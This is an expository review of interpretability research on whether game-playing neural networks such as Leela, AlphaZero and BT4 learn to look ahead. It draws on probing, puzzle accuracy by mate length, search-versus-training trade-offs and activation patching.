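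### Accuracy and the length of the solution

Longer puzzles are harder to solve for a reason that has nothing to do with looking ahead. The solver has to get every one of the player's moves right. If a network finds each move with a probability of 95%, and the errors are independent, it solves

- 0.95³ ≈ 86% of puzzles with three moves by the player;
- 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of puzzles with five.

Accuracy can fall this way even if every move is equally hard. After each correct move, the opponent replies on the board and the network starts again from the new position, so it does not need to compute the whole solution in advance.

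The first move may also be harder to find when its benefit comes later in the line, and this is the effect that matters for look-ahead. Isolating it would require scoring only the first move and comparing short and long puzzles that are otherwise equally difficult.

Accuracy on ordinary positions cannot substitute for the missing figure. One of the 9-million-parameter networks of Ruoss and colleagues chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 63.0% of positions from normal games, yet it solved 83.3% of whole puzzles. If it had a 63% chance of finding each puzzle move, it would solve only a quarter of the puzzles that require three moves from the player. The results probably differ because an ordinary position often has several moves that are about equally good, while a puzzle has one move that stands out.

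Puzzle difficulty ratings do not isolate the effect of solution length either. Lichess bases a puzzle's rating on how often people solve it, and people, like networks, have more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution. But a short combination can also have a high rating if it is hard to notice.

Few published results break accuracy down by the length of the forced line. The clearest come from Lin and colleagues, who tested BT4 without search on puzzles sorted by the number of moves the player needs to give mate. By this count, the knight sacrifice on g6 is a mate in two, because White moves twice and Black once. They used 20,000 positions for each length up to mate in four, and 5,000 for mate in five.

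The second column of the table gives their results. The third shows what BT4's accuracy would be if it found every move with the 99.6% accuracy it has at mate in one. The fourth estimates how often it finds the *first* move, assuming that the published figures count complete solutions. This estimate is the accuracy at each length divided by the accuracy for mates one move shorter, because a correct first move turns a mate in four, for example, into a mate in three.

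| Puzzle | BT4's accuracy | Errors accumulating at a constant rate | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 97.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Mate in 3 | 89.0% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Mate in 4 | 77.6% | 98.4% | 87.2% |
| Mate in 5 | 70.7% | 98.0% | 91.1% |

Accumulating errors would reduce accuracy only to 98.0% at mate in five, far above the observed 70.7%, so the moves must be harder in the longer puzzles. Lin and colleagues do not specify whether BT4 had to find the complete solution or only the first move. If only the first move counted, the second column already gives first-move accuracy. Accuracy on individual moves falls with distance under either reading, but more steeply under this one.

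The estimates in the last column are rough because they assume that the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as a typical mate in four from the other set. The apparent recovery at mate in five probably occurs because this assumption fails, rather than because BT4 finds more distant mates easier. The puzzles at each length are different, and the longest ones were rare enough to limit the sample.

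The decline is gradual, possibly because BT4 calculates to different depths in different positions. If it calculated every line to the same depth and guessed beyond it, accuracy might fall suddenly past that depth. BT4 could also find many first moves without representing the mate at all. A mate in five ends on the 9th move of the line, but a first move that drives the king into the open with check may look strong even to a player who hasn't calculated that far.

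Motif recall can also explain the decline. Long mating combinations probably occur less often in the training games, and more varied positions lead to them, so a network would have fewer similar examples to learn from. The figures do not show whether BT4 finds the first move of a longer mate harder because it cannot calculate far enough or because it has seen fewer similar patterns. They also cover only mates in chess. Ladders in Go can run for dozens of moves and are much harder for raw networks to read, and Leela has trouble with some chess positions that depend on parity rather than on length.

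### Replacing search with training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a network can replace by training longer on the game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine cells and saved them at many stages of training. On the largest board, a selection of these networks played with search trees of 1 to 512 positions, where a tree of one position means the network plays without search.

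Ten times as much training compute allowed a program to play at the same strength with about one fifteenth of the compute during the game. This continued down to a tree of one position. As a formula, for a fixed Elo rating,

(compute during play) ∝ (compute during training)^(−1.18),

since 10^1.18 is about 15. A program that needs 225 units of compute per move could manage with one unit after a hundredfold increase in training. Training is expensive, but its cost occurs once, while the cost of search returns on every move.

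Jones had expected compute to help much more during play than during training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve only the decision on the board, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions the program might meet. This also explains why search remains useful for strong networks, since it can focus compute on one position, including an unusual one that contributed little to training.

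The trade does not show that the network has learned to search internally. In Jones's results, a program with twice as much compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that a simple model gives the same result: each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. Strategies that a network had accumulated without any look-ahead could behave like those draws. Jones also found that strength grew smoothly with compute, without a jump that might suggest the discovery of a key idea. The exchange rate may not carry over to chess or Go, because nine-by-nine Hex is small enough for the best programs to match perfect play.

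In chess, Monroe and colleagues compared their 191-million-parameter transformer with a convolutional Leela network of about the same size. The transformer's policy was 278 Elo stronger in the tournament without search, but its advantage was only a little over 100 Elo when both networks ran in the full Leela engine. Draws between very strong programs may explain part of this reduction, but one would also expect a smaller gap if search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

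### Training a network to predict future positions

The networks discussed so far were not explicitly trained to represent the positions that follow their moves. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network called DiffuSearch to do so. Given the current position, it predicts the next four moves and the three positions between them. Stockfish supplied the continuations for training. When DiffuSearch plays, it uses only the first move it predicts.

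DiffuSearch produces the continuation by discrete diffusion. The symbols for the future moves and positions all start as blanks. The network fills them in together, keeps its most confident predictions and turns the others back into blanks to be filled in again. By default it does this 20 times. A prediction about a later position can therefore change the choice of the first move. DiffuSearch runs no tree search, but it uses many more forward passes than a raw network.

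Ye and colleagues compared DiffuSearch with an ordinary transformer of the same design that predicted only the next move. Both had about 7 million parameters. With training data from 10,000 games, DiffuSearch agreed with Stockfish in 41.3% of positions, compared with 22.1% for the ordinary transformer. It solved 39.5% of the puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues' test, while the ordinary transformer solved 4.0%, and its rating in an internal tournament was 653 points higher.

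The network's agreement with Stockfish depended heavily on how it predicted the future. Agreement was 20.6% when it produced the whole continuation at once, slightly worse than when it predicted no future, and 27.4% when it produced the continuation one symbol at a time. Diffusion on the future moves alone, without the positions between them, reduced agreement to 15.1%.

Ye and colleagues then changed the continuations used in training. They kept Stockfish's first move but followed it with random moves and the positions those moves actually led to. The network agreed with Stockfish 39.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% when all the moves were good. When the positions were random too, agreement was 22.7%. The network therefore got about 90% of the improvement without seeing any sensible play beyond the first move. Learning how moves change the board seems to have helped far more than learning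 the principal variation.

DiffuSearch's predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, which complicates its description as implicit search. When it was trained on 10,000 games, nearly all its first moves were legal, but only about half of its moves at the last step were. That is far better than the 1.6% expected from random guessing, but a tree search considers only legal moves. With 100,000 games, more than 90% of the predicted positions were valid and followed correctly from the preceding move.

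Ye and colleagues also report that DiffuSearch beat a transformer with MCTS by more than 500 Elo, but the MCTS in that comparison was unusually weak. With 100,000 training games, adding 100 simulations changed the transformer's rating from 1467 to 1469 and did not improve its puzzle accuracy. They suggest that errors in the value network accumulated during the search. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero and Leela gained hundreds of points from MCTS, so DiffuSearch has not been shown to replace a search guided by a good value network.

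DiffuSearch's lead over the ordinary network also shrank with more data. After training on 100,000 games, DiffuSearch agreed with Stockfish in 48.7% of positions and the ordinary network in 36.6%, a difference of 12 percentage points instead of 19. Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest networks on 10 million games. Explicitly training a network to predict the future of a game may help most when examples are scarce, and a network with enough examples may learn some of the same information from move choices or values alone.

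## Which game concepts does AlphaZero learn, and do any concern future moves?

Although AlphaZero learned chess without human games or human vocabulary, researchers have found that its activations represent many of the ideas chess players use. A few of these ideas concern future moves, such as whether the opponent is threatening mate. They are early evidence that such a network might look ahead, although it could also recognise a threat from the current position alone.

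### Concepts as functions of a position

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The bishop-pair function, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a score, such as one side's piece mobility relative to the other's. The researchers took many functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116, so a computer could label as many positions as they needed. The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human play. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on others.

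AlphaZero's network has 20 layers before its heads, if each block counts as one layer, and each layer produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. A probe for one concept at one layer computes

g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations and w and b are the numbers that the probe learns. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe turns this sum into a probability. Fitting minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖₁, on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

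A sparse probe of this kind can do little calculation itself, so when it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the calculation. But the probe can miss information that is spread over the board. For example, if the network marks a capturable queen at whichever square the queen occupies, the probe may read only the squares where this happens most often.

The researchers fitted a new probe for every concept, at every layer, in many versions of the network saved during a million training steps. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give more of the measurements in the longer preprint, also called *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They scored the probes for numerical concepts by

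r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, g the probe's estimate and c̄ the average value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. At 0.75, the typical error is half the standard deviation of the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

### What-when-where plots

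McGrath and colleagues plot each concept's scores by training step and layer. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what the network represents, when in training this appeared, and where in the network it is. Layer 0, which is the raw input, and step 0, when the network's parameters are random, serve as controls. Many concepts score low in both, so their high scores elsewhere come from something the network learned to compute.

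Many concepts remained hard to read until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy typically rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. These examples show some exceptions.

| Concept | Question about the position | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | How good is the position according to Stockfish 8? | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps on |
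| Check | Is the player to move in check? | Improves over the early layers |
| Queen capture | Can the player to move capture the opponent's queen? | Improves over the early layers, to high accuracy |
| Mate threat | Could the opponent give mate in one move? | Improves throughout the network, to high accuracy |
| Threats | How much are the threats worth according to Stockfish 8? | Fairly low; peaks early, then drops sharply |
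| Material imbalance | How does Stockfish 8 score the mix of pieces? | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Bishop's pawns | How many pawns are on squares of the bishop's color? | Low even at its best |

Concepts about pawns were disproportionately hard to read from the network. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty is the cause, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so the information is spread over more squares. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

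When a score drops in the later layers, the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Material imbalance fits the first explanation. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from a few of Stockfish's concepts, and imbalance contributed almost nothing. Material mattered early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The piece values, measured in pawns, approached those in chess books after 128,000 steps.

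### How the opening moves changed

The network's choice of opening moves changed at about the same time. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained policy gave them roughly equal probability, an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy averaged 2.86 bits over several training runs, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human players' first moves instead became more varied over time. Recorded games from before 1800 have an entropy of 0.33 bits, because nearly all of them start with the king's pawn, while top-level games at the end of the twentieth century have 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

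Most of the change in AlphaZero happened between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. When White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black has four popular replies. The untrained policy gave these a combined probability of 20%, and by the end of this period this had risen to about 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had learned about material and mobility. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test whether one caused the other.

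Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training by studying games between them. He thought that the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated positions and so entered exchanges that lost pieces. The version from 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. Kramnik attributed the next improvement, between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, mainly to a better understanding of king safety. AlphaZero used search in these games, so they do not test the network alone.

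AlphaZero can strongly prefer a move without having calculated that it is better. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, many players now consider Black's two main replies, a knight move and a pawn move, equally good. AlphaZero's policy gave the knight move a probability of about 90% in two of four training runs, and gave the pawn move nearly as much in the other two. The training rule can explain this, because the search's visits follow the policy when two moves have the same value, so nothing corrects a preference that arose by chance.

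### Concepts that involve a move not yet played

Queen capture, threats and mate threat all refer to possible moves that have not been played. Mate threat concerns the most distant move, because it is the player's turn and the opponent's mate would be the second move of the line. Because the probes could detect mate threat, McGrath and colleagues concluded in the preprint that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead" inside the network. The published article makes the more cautious claim that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

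The probes' mistakes provided more evidence. McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest from the true score. In 12 of them, the probe was too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They attribute this to how the two engines search. Stockfish searches until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function does not have to account for the coming capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to judge the position as it stands and would be badly wrong if it counted the black queen as safe.

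This is a good argument that the network takes possible captures into account, but it can do so without representing what happens after them. A rule that a queen under attack is worth less than a safe one would give much the same evaluation. Whether a queen can be captured also depends simply on which squares a piece attacks. Part of the improvement over the early layers occurs because information spreads slowly through a convolutional network, so the first layers can register a capture by a nearby piece but not one by a bishop across the board.

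Mate threat is harder to explain this way. Information can cross a chessboard in about four of AlphaZero's blocks, yet the probes for mate threat kept improving throughout the network. To identify a mate threat, the network has to determine that the opponent has a check, that the king has no safe square, and that no piece can block the check or capture the attacker. It has to compute these facts because the input lists only where the pieces are, but they are all facts about the present board. A network could have learned to recognise many typical mating arrangements, such as a protected queen next to a trapped king, without following the mating move to the position it produces.

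The probe's target also records only whether a mating move exists, not which move it is or which of the player's moves would prevent it. A network might therefore represent the threat without representing how to stop it. Jenner and colleagues' later probe for the 3rd move comes closer to testing for look-ahead, because it has to identify a particular square.

In chess, every concept about future moves is also a function of the present position, so there is no concept that depends only on the future to test for. A perfect player could work out even the best 3rd move from the board. McGrath and colleagues make the related point that a network cannot add information to its input, only make it easier to read. A probe can therefore show that the network has done part of a calculation. Finding out how would take harder tests, such as pairs of positions that look almost identical but differ in whether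 a mate works.

### Concepts drawn from lines of play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that nobody had defined in advance, and they took them from sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search tree contains the line that the search prefers and others that it rejects because they have lower values or fewer visits. The researchers ran the network on the positions along both lines and looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the activations, such that

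v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t.

Here z_t⁺ are the activations for the t-th position of the preferred line and z_t⁻ are those for the rejected line. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, the method chooses the one with the smallest total weight, to exclude irrelevant activations. For plans that avoid something instead of bringing it about, the method reverses the inequality. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line a few moves later, which makes it harder for a meaningless vector to satisfy the conditions.

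In the puzzle where a knight sacrifice on g6 leads to mate by the rook on h4, the preferred line would consist of the sacrifice, the capture and the mate, while a rejected line might begin with a quiet move. A suitable vector would score the positions on the way to mate higher than those after the quiet move. The real lines are longer and the ideas less obvious. In one example, White's bishop goes to g5 only to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached at once. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work a few moves later, when it would otherwise lose.

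Most vectors found this way are familiar or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favored ideas that the network had learned late in training. They then tested whether each concept was teachable:

1. They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, which they call prototypes.
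2. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. They trained the student to match the final network's policy on some of the prototypes.
4. They measured how often the two agreed on the remaining ones.

A student trained on prototypes improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes matched 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. The teachability stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

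The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with grandmaster games. Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from both and tested which set of activations could better reconstruct the concept vector. They kept a vector only if the activations from AlphaZero's games did better however many components they used, and this removed a further 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means rare in grandmaster games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster might still know such an idea but have few occasions to use it.

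### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles made from the surviving concepts. They first tried a set without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero had chosen.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
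|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a net gain of 11 puzzles with that mix of results implies a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is evidence of an improvement, though not overwhelming.

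The cause of the improvement is less clear. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, and the later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

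These concepts are not evidence that the network represents future moves, even though each is meant to explain a plan. The activations come from separate forward passes, one for each position along a line that the search had already found. If a vector scores the position after the 5th move highly, that shows what the network represents when given that position, not that it represented the 5th move when given only the first position. The teaching experiment doesn't show that the network represents later moves either, because a student can learn which first move suits a type of position without representing the rest of the plan. The method identifies what AlphaZero's preferred lines have in common, but the search finds those lines by looking ahead.

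### Human commentary on Go

Go has fewer ready-made concept functions than chess, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used written comments on games instead. They collected 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. They then used probes to predict, from a policy network's activations for each position, whether the comment contained a particular Go term. They examined two convolutional networks, one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and the other ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero.

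The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near the corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating capture, scored 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored only 0.69 and 0.73 respectively. Reviewers often don't mention an obvious atari, so even a network that recognised every atari could not reliably predict which comments mention it.

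For a few patterns, including walls and cuts, the researchers also wrote rules to detect them. Probes for these patterns scored averages of 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the commentators' terms. Probes for the rule-based patterns worked best on the early layers, while those for the commentators' terms worked best on the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this to mean that the later layers hold more abstract ideas, of the kind people mention in comments.

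A network can detect some concepts about future moves without looking ahead. In Go, a group is in atari when the opponent could capture it on the next move, which means it has exactly one liberty, or empty neighboring point. The imitation network received the stones already sorted by their number of liberties, so it could have found every atari in its input without considering captures.

### Hex concepts that the program fails to use

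Lovering and colleagues trained probes for nine patterns in Hex, alongside their tests of play. For each pattern, they made 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered. In their short-term setting, the pattern was already connected to the edges of the board, so using it would win the game. In their long-term setting, it was unconnected, and using it would help but not win immediately.

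The probes detect short-term patterns best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations that are simpler than a plan moving closer to execution from layer to layer. Detecting a short-term pattern may take more layers because checking its connection to both edges requires information from the whole board. Short-term patterns also win at once, so they bear directly on the choice of move, which the network makes at the end. Under either explanation, the short-term and long-term settings differ in which stones are on the board now, so the probe does not have to identify any future move.

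The program learned to use patterns that help a player connect, but it did less well with cells where a stone is wasted, such as dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. The probes could detect wasted-cell patterns, though less accurately than connection patterns, but the finished program still played wasted moves in 25% of the tests.

A network can therefore carry some information about a concept while the program plays as if it did not. Lovering and colleagues suggest the training objective as a likely reason, because a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won or lost, so training does little to discourage it. The weaker encoding may also have contributed, and they did not check whether the program and the probes made errors on the same boards.

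### Present in the activations, but used?

The main objection to all these results, as to probes generally, is that the network may never use the information a probe detects, or may use something else that usually occurs with it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and cannot distinguish a concept from a close substitute. Testing on new positions does not help if the substitute occurs with the concept there too.

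The controls address a narrower objection, that the probes would have succeeded without anything the network learned. In chess, McGrath and colleagues tested this directly by comparing the probes with ones trained on the raw input and on an untrained network. They also trained probes on random labels, which scored zero everywhere, so the original probes were not just memorising positions.

Lovering and colleagues rearranged the cells of every Hex board in the same way and trained control probes on the result. The rearranged boards contain the same information but no longer make sense as Hex, so the original probes' results count as evidence only to the extent that they beat the control probes. The original probes easily found two ladder patterns along the edge of the board but did little better than the control probes, so their success on these patterns is weak evidence.

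Tomlin and colleagues compared the 30 Go terms with 60 ordinary words. The Go terms were easier to predict overall, and easier from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But one ordinary word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari". The researchers think it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts. If so, the probes for Go terms could also be detecting related concepts, so a high score for a single term is weak evidence that the network has learned that term's concept.

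None of these controls shows that the network uses a concept. Testing that requires changing the concept and seeing whether the move changes, which is difficult because chess concepts are interdependent. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check. Changing the position so that the queen can no longer be captured would also change other concepts. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that no real position produces, where its output means little.

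More recent work intervenes directly on chess transformers. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, which imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much a given move's score changed. When the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for a knight fork of king and queen were on average 0.88 layers deeper. In the same positions, the heads that mattered for the best alternative move shifted by only about a third of a layer.

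Litman also compared puzzles with mates in one, two and three. The extra shift for the winning move was 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, with overlapping margins of error. The shift toward deeper layers with greater skill was therefore no larger for longer mates, although it might have been if those layers carried the calculation further. But the experiment measures how the computation moves as the rating changes, not how many layers each mate needs. It shows that particular heads affect the score of a fork or a mating move, but not whether those heads represent the moves that follow.

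## Does Leela use future moves when it chooses the present one?

Jenner and colleagues intervened on Leela at the squares where particular future moves would land. They found that in many difficult tactical positions, the probability Leela gives to the right move depends heavily on the activations on the target square of the 3rd move, the player's next move after the opponent replies. Their evidence comes from activation patching, ablating attention weights, and a probe that identifies the 3rd move's target square 92% of the time. They called the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of the paper, released in June 2024, and "clear evidence" in the conference version.

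### Puzzles that a much smaller network cannot solve

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage, and only one move keeps it. Each puzzle in the set comes with a principal variation of at least three moves.

Early experiments on ordinary puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. In the forum post that Jenner and colleagues published about the project, Jenner suggests that many of these puzzles were easy enough to solve by matching patterns. The researchers therefore brought in a second network, Little Demon 2, a convolutional relative of Leela with only 390,000 parameters. Leela has about 280 times as many. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

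1. The small network gives each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
2. Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes easy puzzles. The second leaves only puzzles that Leela solves, so the researchers know which line to look for. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be representing any of many bad lines. The third condition makes the opponent's reply predictable. If the reply were uncertain, the 3rd move would be too. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

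Jenner and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and did not adjust them in response to later experiments. No condition requires a puzzle to show any particular effect inside the network. Both facts make it less likely that such a strict filter produced the results. But the filter does limit how far the results apply. In the discussion under the post, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

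Using only solved puzzles creates another difficulty, because the best continuation is also the one Leela would play. An experiment therefore cannot show whether the network represents the line because it is good or because Leela is about to play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) does report similar though somewhat smaller causal effects in puzzles that Leela fails.

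The comparison with a small network can also select puzzles that don't require calculation. Some of the 22,500 puzzles may be hard for Little Demon 2 because it cannot look ahead, and others because it lacks the capacity to store the relevant pattern. A network with 280 times as many parameters can store many more patterns, in much finer detail. The filter removes positions that a simple rule can solve, but a sufficiently detailed rule could still solve the rest.

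The filtering also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the filtered set, the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square, up from 47% in the original set. Usually the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the puzzle with the knight on g6. Sacrifices are probably hard for the small network to find, so the first condition favors them. This mix affects all the results that follow, because the effects are noticeably weaker in the other 17%.

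### Alterations that hardly affect the small network

The usefulness of activation patching depends largely on the altered position. When the researchers used another puzzle picked at random, many parts of the network seemed important, which did not help them locate anything. Small manual changes worked much better if they affected the best move for a reason that was not obvious. The researchers used the small network to find such changes automatically.

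For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred altered positions. Each one adds a pawn to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves one other piece to an empty square. The program then narrowed them down as follows:

- It kept an alteration only if Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10%.
- It discarded the alteration if the small network's log odds for that move fell by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 takes a move from 10% to about 8%. Larger falls often had an obvious cause, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the target square.
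- It discarded the alteration if Leela's value output improved much for the player. In those cases the solution often lost probability only because something better had appeared, such as an enemy queen that the player could take.

From the remaining alterations, the program picked the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's mating square, h4, and Black's king on h8. Anything on h6 blocks the check, so the sacrifice no longer works. A rule that favors a knight on g6 whenever the enemy king has few squares to move to would lead to the sacrifice in both positions.

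### From h6 to h4 to g6

Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, one at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell with each patch.

In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order, with the altered square first, then the 3rd move's target, then the 1st move's target.

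The network's architecture explains the start and end of this sequence. At the input, the two positions differ only where the researchers changed them, so replacing the activations on h6 at that stage is almost the same as giving Leela the altered position. Attention then spreads the difference to other squares. At the output, the policy head scores the knight move using only its source and target squares, so any information that counts against the move must reach one of those squares by the last layer.

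The architecture doesn't require the information to pass through h4. It could just as well go directly from h6 to g6, since any square can draw on information from any other within a single layer. But in layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential square in each puzzle from the 61 that are neither the altered square nor the target of the 1st or 3rd move. Its effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%, whereas the effect of the 3rd move's target square would lower it to 13%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle, while the solution fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance.

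Leela gives the right move a probability of at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the altered one, a difference of at least 2.2 in log odds. Replacing the activations on all 64 squares would reproduce the whole difference. The 1.88 from a single square is therefore a substantial share of it, though the average difference may be well above 2.2.

Jenner and colleagues report a margin of ±0.04 for the 1.88. The sampling error is tiny because they used thousands of puzzles, but they warn that unknown systematic errors could be much larger. One possible source is that the 3rd move is often a capture. Its target square already holds an enemy piece, possibly a valuable one, and the network would need information about that piece even if it didn't look ahead. This can't explain the knight puzzle, where h4 is empty until the rook arrives. Averaging captures and moves to empty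 squares separately would show how much this matters in other puzzles.

Jenner told Filan he doubts that the 3rd move's target squares just happen to matter for simpler reasons, because patching them has a larger average effect than patching the most influential of the other squares. This is a strong argument against the idea that some squares near the king always matter, but a weaker one against the idea that h4 is part of a stored pattern.

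The network appears to store information about a move mainly on the square where the piece lands. Patching the square where the 3rd move starts has much less effect than patching the square where it ends. The same is true of the 1st move, even though the policy head uses both squares to score it, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why.

### The opponent's missing reply

In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves have different target squares, patching the 2nd move's target shows no comparable effect. This is surprising, because a chess player who calculates the knight sacrifice has to consider the pawn capture, since the rook gives mate only after Black has taken the knight. The knight puzzle itself can't be used to test the 2nd move's target separately, because both moves land on g6. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted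 the puzzles by which target squares coincide and likewise found no group in which a separate 2nd square played a significant direct role.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, because the filter keeps only puzzles in which even the small network finds it. Hiding the opponent's best reply from the network also may not make the player's first move look any worse, since White would usually be at least as well off if Black did not take the knight on g6.

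Another possible reason is that patching can detect information only if it differs between the two positions. In the knight puzzle, taking the knight may remain Black's natural reply when something stands on h6. If so, the activations that represent the capture would be much the same in both positions, and exchanging them would change little even if the network relied on them. Such cases are likely because the procedure picks alterations that barely change the small network's output.

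There are some signs that Leela represents the opponent's reply. Cruz's probes could read the 2nd move's target square from the activations. In a post with colleagues, Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, though the researchers never examined this head systematically. But no experiment here has shown that Leela uses the reply when it chooses the 1st move; the causal evidence concerns the player's own later move.

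### Backward in time: one weight in L12H12

If the information about the rook's move is on h4 in layer 10 and matters on g6 a few layers later, some part of the network must move it there. Only attention moves information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

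Vasil Georgiev, one of the researchers, noticed that head L12H12 often has a large weight for moving information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. In 29.8% of puzzles, this is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the knight puzzle, it is the weight for moving information from h4 to g6.

Jenner and colleagues call this moving information "backward in time", meaning backward in the order of moves on the board. The rook would reach h4 two moves after the knight reaches g6, so information that passes from h4 to g6 goes from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The computation still runs forward through the layers, and both squares belong to the same board position throughout. A network would need some connection of this kind to take the 3rd move into account when choosing the 1st.

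To test it, they set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Removing the other 4,095 weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

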